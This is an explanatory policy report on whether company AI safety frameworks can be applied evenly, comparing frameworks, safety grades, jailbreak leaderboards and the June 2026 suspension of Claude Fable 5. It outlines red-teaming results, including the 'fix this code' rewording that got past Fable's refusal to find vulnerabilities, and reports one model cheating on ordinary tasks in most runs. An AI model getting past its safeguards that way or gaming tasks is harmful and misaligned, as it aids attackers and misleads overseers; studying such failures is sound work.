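# Whether voluntary AI safety frameworks from leading companies can be applied evenly across the industry

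## What company safety frameworks are and what applying them evenly would mean

A company safety framework is a document in which an AI developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic calls its version a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. They mainly concern frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest general capability of their time, and severe dangers such as help with biological weapons or automated cyberattacks. Companies write these frameworks themselves and began doing so voluntarily, which raises the question of whether such rules can bind every developer equally, including those that never volunteered.

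In 2023 the Biden administration collected voluntary safety commitments from fifteen AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024, according to the White House. Also in 2023, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, proposed the kind of safety framework this report discusses, and Anthropic published the first one that September. The British and South Korean governments then secured an international pledge, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. According to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*, they promised not to develop or deploy systems whose risks they could not sufficiently mitigate. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* contains the text of the pledge, which commits signatories to keep risks below thresholds they define in advance, assign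 internal responsibility for this, and be suitably transparent to outsiders, but provides for no inspector or penalty.

Four more companies signed later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve of the twenty signatories as having published a framework by December 2025, though the number may have changed since. Several of the twelve have revised their frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists fuller versions from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some companies now keep two sets of documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with Californian and European requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

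### What a framework contains

A framework is a series of conditional commitments. The company first names the risks it will track. METR found that the most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each risk, the company describes a threat model, which is a plausible path from the AI system to the harm. For cyberattacks, it might list every step an attacker must complete and look for the one where unskilled attackers usually get stuck, because AI help would matter most there.

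The next element is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that triggers stronger safeguards once a model reaches it. Companies could in principle use another kind of threshold, such as a certain probability of disaster. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains why most do not. (The Forum is the industry body of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) Although a probability of disaster would measure the risk more directly, nobody can estimate it reliably, whereas companies can at least test a model's capabilities.

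The tests range from question sets and hacking puzzles to simulated networks, probing by human experts, and controlled trials that compare people working with and without the model. Developers often test before adding any safeguards, to find the model's full ability, then again with the safeguards in place and once more close to release. One result is rarely enough to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, so companies weigh several kinds of evidence. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the right combination remains unclear.

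If a model crosses a capability threshold, the company has committed to applying the safeguards it attached to that threshold. A safeguard is any measure that limits misuse or misbehaviour, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, classifiers (programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs), monitoring of users, or security against theft of the model. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison include safeguards for deployment, but only nine include capability thresholds, and only eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. The remaining element is a decision procedure, in which the frameworks give authority largely to people inside the company.

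### One threshold and what it triggers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from 8 July, gives a fairly concrete example. Its lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. For models with that ability Anthropic commits to maintain or improve on a package it calls ASL-3 protections:

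- classifiers at least as robust as the first generation of its own "Constitutional Classifiers";
- access controls for trusted users whom it exempts from those classifiers;
- expert attacks on its own defences, rewards for outsiders who find holes, and intelligence on new jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards;
- security controls, among other things against theft of the model.

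Anthropic does not specify in advance which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. Its staff write up the evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with development and release. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

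Anthropic also sets out what it thinks every frontier developer should do at the same threshold. The developer should make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether by using its products or by stealing the model. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it. The next threshold concerns novel weapons whose design now depends on a small pool of world-leading specialists. There, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at "SL4", a demanding level defined by the research institute RAND. For itself, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more kinds of use.

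Anthropic declines to commit unilaterally to its industry-wide recommendations because it sees a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. It suggests that outside bodies with authority over all relevant frontier developers could best implement the recommendations. Anthropic is therefore already promising less than it believes the risk calls for, because other developers might not take the same precautions.

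OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows what can happen when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes two levels, "High" for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" for capabilities that could open unprecedented ones. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It paused a significant share of its Astra and cyber research until the work could meet a tougher security standard, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it placed Astra at the Critical level, a first for an OpenAI model, and explained the decision in *Path to Astra*. The threshold therefore had consequences, but OpenAI made the determination itself, under rules that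 it had written and had already decided to rewrite.

### Closed models, open weights and the lines that laws draw

Anthropic's package relies on the developer controlling access to the model. The developer of a closed model has that control because people can use the model only through the developer's own or licensed services. It can screen each request, watch for patterns of abuse, cut off an account or withdraw the model altogether. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and then run or modify the model. The downloaded copy keeps its refusal training, but the new owner can try to train it away. The copy does not include the classifiers and monitoring that run on the developer's servers, and the developer cannot recall it.

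Open and closed models also affect each other. A developer can train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", a technique called distillation. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to Congress as head of the Frontier Model Forum, Meserole (2026) said that this can transfer the teacher's capabilities without its safeguards, and that open release then puts those capabilities within reach of malicious users of all kinds. His organisation's members have a commercial interest in stopping rivals from copying their models. His point still matters for evenness, because strict rules for closed models protect less if the same capabilities soon circulate in models not subject to those rules. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI wants discussions of common international standards to cover both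 open and closed models.

Lawmakers need a way to decide which developers a rule covers before anyone has tested a model. One option is a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model, which developers can estimate in advance. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this is the easiest kind of threshold to measure, but more computation does not always mean more risk. The Forum suggests using compute only as a first filter and then comparing the model's abilities with those of a reference model. A revenue threshold instead applies to companies whose yearly income passes a set figure. This spares small firms the cost of compliance but misses a small firm whose model is dangerous. Distillation worsens both problems, since it can give a cheaper model abilities that were expensive to develop.

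### Four tests of evenness

"Applied evenly" could mean several things, and a scheme can succeed on one while failing on the others. Four tests keep them apart.

- Coverage: which developers and models a rule reaches. Mistral AI signed the Seoul commitments but appears in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* among six signatories that had published no framework by late 2025.
- Common standard: whether the same risk triggers the same duty at every developer. Under the wording in force in January 2026, a model could have crossed Amazon's cyber threshold by helping a moderately skilled person find and exploit new vulnerabilities, yet fallen short of Meta's, which described automated attacks on well-protected networks and software.
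- Verification: whether someone other than the developer checks compliance, with comparable access everywhere. The researchers behind *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined twelve frameworks and found commitments so vague that it was difficult to determine whether companies had kept them.
- Sanction: what happens to a developer that breaks the rule or declines to join. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) the company restated a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards, and in February 2026 it replaced that unconditional commitment through its own amendment procedure.

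Audits and penalties cannot make safety frameworks even across the industry while each company writes its own. Suppose an independent auditor confirmed that every company had fully followed its framework. Companies would still be writing the standards by which others grade them, as the Midas Project, a watchdog group, points out in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Under enforced self-regulation, the state punishes a company for breaking rules the company wrote itself, so each company can still choose a different standard.

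### Why the same words can bind unequally

Even if every developer adopted the same framework word for word, much would still depend on how each one interpreted its adjectives. Several companies set their cyber thresholds at "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help to an attacker, and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer must judge for itself how much help that is. Test results would also differ. A company that gives its model hacking tools and spends weeks drawing out its best performance will find more danger than one that runs a quick check, and the Forum sees no standard method that would make their results comparable. As a result, the company that tests more thoroughly may face stricter requirements.

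How hard a rule is to follow also depends on a developer's size and how it releases its models. Anthropic promises to share each unredacted Risk Report with at least 200 employees, so that many insiders can object if the public version misleads. That is a modest internal check in a company of several thousand, but a developer with fifty staff could not comply. A duty to detect and stop misuse may amount to a ban on releasing open-weight models, while for developers of closed models it is an engineering task.

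A company's position in the race can also determine whether a clause binds it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it commits to delaying its own until it can make a strong safety case. If every company copied that clause, it would bind at most one of them at a time. Anthropic makes a similar commitment if all competitors at that level can make strong safety arguments of their own. If every company copied that one, a single rival unable to make such an argument would release all the others from it. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, but that is a statement of intent and gives outsiders little to hold it to.

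Identical duties would therefore be a poor measure of fairness. Google DeepMind (2025) describes its framework as addressing risks in proportion to their severity, and that principle seems right for an industry-wide rule as well. Every developer should face the same schedule of duties, which should increase with the risk posed by what its models can do and how it releases them. A company whose best model could not help anyone build a weapon would have to do little beyond showing this. Anthropic accepts a version of this principle when it recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. The word "unnecessary" matters because a small developer with a highly dangerous model should still have some of the heaviest duties.

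A harder problem is whether to measure risk in absolute terms or relative to what competitors have already released. A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because equally capable models are available elsewhere. Anthropic permits this argument, but requires explicit approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust when it plays a major role in a decision to proceed. In the framework that METR compared, Meta set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On a plain reading, a second model with the same ability could fall below a threshold that the first had crossed. The argument can be sound for one company on one occasion, but if every developer may use it, each can point to the others, and the duties shrink across the industry even though no model has become safer.

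## How far companies' frameworks and safeguards already differ

Some outside evaluators grade what AI companies publish about their safety practices, while others attack the models and count how often the safeguards fail. Both methods show wide differences between companies, but a company's ranking can change considerably depending on the method.

### Grades for nine companies

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes its AI Safety Index twice a year. The July 2026 edition compares nine companies on 37 indicators, which range from tests for dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The Institute collected public documents up to 3 June and sent every company a survey, which five returned. Seven outside experts, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the companies against fixed standards in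 six domains. Each expert graded the domains they knew and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.0 (A). The table gives the overall results and three of the six domains.

| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment | Current harms | Published framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | C+ | B- | Yes |
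| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | D+ | D- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | C- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | No |

Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the 2024 Seoul pledge for outsiders to check. Mistral signed the pledge but had no framework when the Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026.

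The three Chinese companies are harder to judge because, as the Institute notes, Chinese developers answer more to state regulation than to voluntary promises. The Institute gave its reviewers a summary of the Chinese rules so that they would not mark companies down merely for working under a different system. But it found that no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses frontier risks, so the lack of a company framework leaves a gap in how those risks are covered.

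Publishing a safety framework does not guarantee that a company will do well on other measures of safety. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have not published one, yet both scored higher than Meta and xAI for current harms, a domain that includes safety benchmarks and the record of real incidents.

The Institute concluded that the existing frameworks "have weak teeth", meaning that they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority over decisions. OpenAI's leadership can override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives. Reviewers found that Meta's framework does not give the board power over deployment decisions and that xAI's does not define any decision-maker.

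Nearly all nine companies were similarly weak in some areas. None had run controlled trials with human participants to measure how much the flagship models under review help people cause harm. Almost none had obtained an independent review of their safety evaluations. Outside testers examined models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but the companies offered to pay them, which the Institute regards as a limit on their independence.

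### How much harm counts as severe

Companies also differ widely in the harms they set out to prevent, according to the documents the Institute collected for its reviewers. For OpenAI, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. xAI sets its threshold at more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Google DeepMind does not give a numerical threshold.

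Anthropic uses two definitions of "catastrophic risk". Its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it keeps alongside the Responsible Scaling Policy, covers large-scale harms such as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, in wording close to that of new state laws. The Responsible Scaling Policy reserves the term for the most extreme risks, such as threats to human existence.

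A chemical weapon attack that killed 200 people would fall under xAI's definition and Anthropic's compliance framework, but not OpenAI's definition. The practical difference may be smaller than these figures suggest, because companies usually apply safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, and a model able to help kill 200 people may well be able to help kill thousands. But a regulator who told every company to prevent "severe harm" as its own framework defines it would be giving them different instructions.

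The Institute recommends measurable thresholds to several companies, but xAI's case suggests that numbers alone would not be enough. xAI set numerical thresholds for biological and chemical misuse and for loss of control, and it tests models for misuse against an internal set of questions. The Institute found no procedure linking a breach of those thresholds to a release decision, so its reviewers considered the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

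### What happened when testers attacked the models

Companies often describe their safeguards by comparing a new model with one of their older ones. For instance, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol. Customers learn from this that OpenAI's safeguards have improved, but not how they compare with Google's.

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, tried to create a common measure of companies' safeguards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks against flagship models from four developers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 (listed under the company's newer name, SpaceXAI). They built 1,500 attacks, mostly by adapting and combining public methods. A program assembled 1,000 of them at random, and an experienced human attacker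 designed the other 500.

The team wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each attack on a small sample and dropped it if it worked on fewer than half of the sampled requests. They then ran the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in a domain. If an attack obtained usable help on at least 75% of them, the team counted it as a universal jailbreak, meaning that a malicious user could reuse it for most questions in that field.

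| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

More than three quarters of the expert's attacks worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, and nearly half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The cost of breaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyberattacks alone. The search never succeeded against the two stronger models, so their cost is a statistical lower bound. By that estimate, they were at least 240 times as expensive to break as Grok 4.5 and at least 50 times as expensive as Gemini 3.1 Pro.

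The difference seems to hold across releases. Timm and colleagues also tested the previous Claude and GPT flagships and again found no universal jailbreaks. The expert had found ten in biology for xAI's previous model, Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 had none in biology, but about as many as Grok 4.3 or more in each of the other four domains. The researchers attribute the stronger results for Claude and GPT to more than a year of work on layered defences, which Anthropic and OpenAI had begun deploying by mid-2025.

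The testing conditions were nearly the same for all four models, though FAR.AI describes them as identical. The team tested Gemini 3.1 Pro about two weeks before the other three and allowed different maximum answer lengths. It also screened the two stronger models at a medium reasoning setting and the two weaker ones, Grok and Gemini, at a high setting. This last difference should have favoured the weaker two, because models generally become harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer.

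Errors in the automated grading probably did not create the gap either. Compared with human labels on 600 responses, the automated graders missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes. The true number of successful jailbreaks may therefore be higher than the published one.

The dollar costs assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay. The team excluded attacks that adapt to a model's replies, which cost more but can work against well-defended models. It also counted how often safeguards failed without checking whether the answers were accurate, so a weak model could fail constantly while giving bad advice.

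FAR.AI's main policy argument, set out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), is that someone refused by one model will try others, so everyone's security depends on the models within reach that have the weakest safeguards. That seems right where those models are capable enough to do serious damage. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were their developers' flagships, which makes the concern plausible, but a full answer would require measuring each model's capability as well as its safeguards.

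### A proposed minimum for everyone

Along with the results, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, intended as a floor for all frontier models. To meet it, a developer must deploy reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily discovered version of the jailbreak methods used in the researchers' tests can reliably extract usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks.

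FAR.AI cautions that a model could meet the standard and still be broken by an attack outside the collection. A failure is more informative, because it shows that an attacker can break the model with methods that competing developers already stop. Several developers run the necessary defences in production and have described them publicly, so a company whose model fails needs money and engineering time more than new research.

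Of the four tests of evenness, the Minimal Standard does best on having a common standard, because every developer faces the same attacks and pass mark. Verification is also fairly simple, because FAR.AI accessed all the models through their developers' APIs, the interfaces that other companies' software uses, without relying on internal records. Coverage is narrower, since the first edition includes only four American developers of closed models. Several of the recommended defences, such as filters and monitoring of the model's reasoning, work best when the developer runs the model itself.

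The only sanction for failing the standard is bad publicity. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, use it to target limited testing budgets, and refer to it in international discussions. Procurement seems the most promising of these, because a company that failed could lose government contracts.

The Minimal Standard would also give developers a useful incentive. It defines adequate protection by what leading companies have already put into production, so when one of them improves its defences, the others eventually have to do more to meet the standard. By contrast, several company frameworks now let the company relax its own rules when competitors are careless.

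### The retreat from promises to pause

Anthropic is the clearest example of a company loosening its own framework. In February 2026, version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the unconditional pledge to hold back a potentially catastrophic model if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic argued that pausing alone would let the least careful developers set the pace.

Members of the Future of Life Institute's panel rejected this reasoning. One wrote that "Anthropic's retreat on its safety framework has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The panel thought a promise to pause should not depend on what competitors do, since conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom.

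The dates only partly support the charge that Anthropic undermined the others. The panel criticised OpenAI for allowing itself to adjust its requirements in response to competitors' behaviour, but the version of the Preparedness Framework it reviewed dates from April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change. Reviewers saw a similar retreat at Google DeepMind and Meta, which both updated their frameworks in April 2026. Those two may have followed Anthropic, or all four companies may have responded to the same commercial pressure.

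FAR.AI's results partly support Anthropic's argument. If Anthropic had withheld Claude Fable 5 in July, a malicious user could still have used Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose safeguards were far easier to defeat. But the argument applies only to dangers that other companies' models already pose. When a developer's model can do something dangerous that no rival's can, withholding it does keep people from getting that ability for a while. A promise to pause would matter most in this situation.

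The critics also have a good case about credibility, because competitors and governments can't rely much on a pledge that a company can withdraw when it becomes burdensome. Withdrawing a central pledge did not visibly damage Anthropic's standing in the Index. The company remained at the top, with its overall grade unchanged from the previous edition at C+ and the highest grade for safety frameworks, though it might have done better had it kept the pledge.

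### What the scorecards miss

The Institute acknowledges that it depends on what companies choose to disclose. It cannot verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling whether a company that discloses little is actually doing little. Some of its indicators give companies credit for communication itself, including answering the Institute's survey and endorsing an October 2025 statement that called for prohibiting the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. These may be reasonable signs of a company's attitude, but they don't measure whether its safeguards work.

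Google DeepMind did much better in the Index than in FAR.AI's tests. It received the same C+ for risk assessment as Anthropic and OpenAI, and its overall score was about three times xAI's. In FAR.AI's tests, however, Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that were cheap to break, as was Grok 4.5. These results are compatible, since a company can assess risks conscientiously and still build weak defences. But the Index would have misled anyone who used it to decide which models are safe to release.

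The problem is worse with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT score companies only on disclosure. According to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers changed some criteria and added companies in between. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models withstood FAR.AI's attacks, finished in the middle. Outsiders need companies to disclose information before they can check anything else, but disclosure is a poor substitute for those checks.

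Attack tests avoid that weakness, but their results depend heavily on the choice of test. Researchers at Cisco, the networking company, tested 15 closed models with single messages and then with longer conversations in which the attacker could adapt. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), the two methods ranked the models differently. Anthropic's models were the best at refusing single harmful messages, but attackers' success rates against them rose from the low single digits to between 11% and 16% in longer conversations. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did relatively badly on single messages but had the lowest failure rate in longer conversations, at about 8%.

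A model's settings also affect how well it resists attacks. Cisco's attackers succeeded 88% of the time in conversation with Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was off, and roughly half as often when it was on. If a rule capped the success rate of attacks, a developer might pass or fail depending on which settings the inspector tested. The rule would have to specify the settings, presumably including the default that most customers use.

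Results also go out of date quickly. F5 Labs, the research arm of the security company F5, reported in *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) that Grok 4.5 had entered its rankings at the bottom, consistent with FAR.AI's finding. A later edition of F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* ranks Grok 4.5's successor, Grok 4.7, third. F5's method differs from FAR.AI's, so this does not prove that xAI has fixed the specific weaknesses FAR.AI found, but July's results may no longer describe xAI's current model.

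The most recent broad comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, an AI safety company that runs its own tests on new models. In its November 2026 reports, Gray Swan put the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons would succeed at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, so a persistent attacker could succeed more often than these figures suggest.

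Differences are larger for other hazards. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model processes. Attackers compromised it 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 94.3% for an open-weight model from Nvidia. But a different Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated on ordinary tasks in 62.8% of runs, compared with 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. A single grade for Google would hide most of this variation, which is a good reason for any common rule to set separate requirements for each model and hazard.

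## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The government acted on a report that Fable had a jailbreak. Anthropic says competitors' models could do everything the report described, yet the government left those models on the market. The case is a useful test of even application because it involved a severe and immediate sanction, which the company frameworks lack.

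### From release to return

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic released Fable to the public on 9 June with strong safeguards against misuse, including cyberattacks. It gave Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, trusted organisations that use the model to find and patch software flaws. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*, Anthropic had described Fable as similar in capability to Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April and considered too good at finding vulnerabilities for general release.

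Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable's safeguards that same week. Anthropic showed their report to Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, and she described it in the company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, along with new code in which they had planted flaws, and asked Fable to "review the code for security issues". Fable refused, but when they asked it to "fix this code", it did. After several manual steps, they had scripts that tested the fixes. *‘Fix this code’* (Kahn, 2026) explains that a model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

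Amazon notified Anthropic. Then, on 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about something else, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). The officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those from other labs. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

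Accounts of 12 June differ. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei declined. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using either model. By about 10 p.m. the company had switched both off for everyone.

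Senior Anthropic engineers travelled to Washington that weekend, but the talks had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier.

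### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

The Commerce Department acted under export control law, which restricts what American companies may send abroad. Under the law's "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Sharing it with a French engineer in San Francisco on a temporary visa, for example, counts as an export to France. The order therefore covered customers abroad, many customers in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff.

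Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The order took effect immediately, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had warned of criminal and civil penalties. Blocking everyone was the only quick way to be sure of blocking foreigners. Many business customers had also built Anthropic's models into their own software. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a foreign employee could then reach Fable through an internal tool without logging in to Fable itself.

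The letter was an "is informed" notice, which lets the department confidentially tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export, without first publishing a rule or inviting comments. The department had previously used such notices to block sales of advanced chips to China. They are quick to issue but uneven by design, because each one binds only the company that receives it.

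Legal scholars disagree about whether the department had the authority to issue the order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions that authority. The department cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. Neither establishes that using a model over the internet is an export. A user sends a prompt and gets a reply, but never receives the model's weights or source code. The department has previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. It could respond that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities through distillation. But the rules on deemed exports exempt compiled software, even though a skilled person can sometimes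 reconstruct the source code from it.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written the day before the letter became public, Rozenshtein (2026) found the authority plausible. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might fit that definition. But he thought a ban on all foreign access would still require showing that Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was what the two sides disagreed about. He also noted that in January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests many lawmakers thought the existing law didn't cover it. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on similar grounds. The government lifted the controls a week later, which seems to have left the question open.

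Even under the broadest interpretation, export controls give the US government little power over models that foreign companies develop or that anyone can already download. Moussouris expected many of these models to match Fable and Mythos within months.

### Whether other models could do the same

On the day of the shutdown, Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it had confirmed the capability in the report was widely available, including from OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It published fuller results of this comparison on 30 June in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

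According to that account, Fable had identified a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including GPT-5.4 and several older Claude models, such as the small, cheap Haiku 4.5.

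Independent support for this is limited. Moussouris agreed that every capable model can do this kind of work, but this was her expert opinion, and she did not describe rerunning the tests on competitors' models. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer, though she told The Atlantic that it wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that called for the government to lift the controls and named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that could review code in a similar way. By Moussouris's account, she seemed to be the only outside expert who had read the report, so the other signatories could vouch for what these models generally do but not for this comparison.

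CAISI, the Commerce Department's body for testing AI models, examined Fable's old and new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is encouraging, but this account of the findings comes from Anthropic and doesn't address what other models can do.

No outside group appears to have published a rerun of the comparison. Anthropic didn't say how many attempts each model needed, which matters because a model that succeeds once in fifty tries is less useful to an attacker than one that succeeds every time. Its claim is still probably right, because fixing known flaws is ordinary work for current coding models, and both Amazon and the government have the report and could have contradicted Anthropic. If the claim is right, the finding was a poor reason for singling out Fable, though Fable might still have been more dangerous than the others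 in ways the report didn't show.

### What Anthropic conceded and what it asked for

Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak exposed only routine defensive work, but it still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags harmless requests more often during everyday coding, and some users complained that the model had become worse, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Moussouris had predicted this, arguing that nobody could remove the behaviour without making the model less useful to defenders.

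When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic's system passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that Anthropic says reproduced both the vulnerabilities and the exploit. The change makes some sense as a way to keep a more powerful model away from anything resembling hacking, but it does much less to keep this particular ability away from attackers.

Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

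- early access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a broad release;
- prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, with the chance to test any new safeguards built in response;
- dedicated staff and computing power for joint research;
- work with the government and other developers towards "a common industry bar", meaning a shared but voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

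The first three add duties only for Anthropic, so companies are treated less evenly unless competitors accept similar duties. The fourth would spread the burden among companies, and so would a shared scale for rating jailbreaks that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

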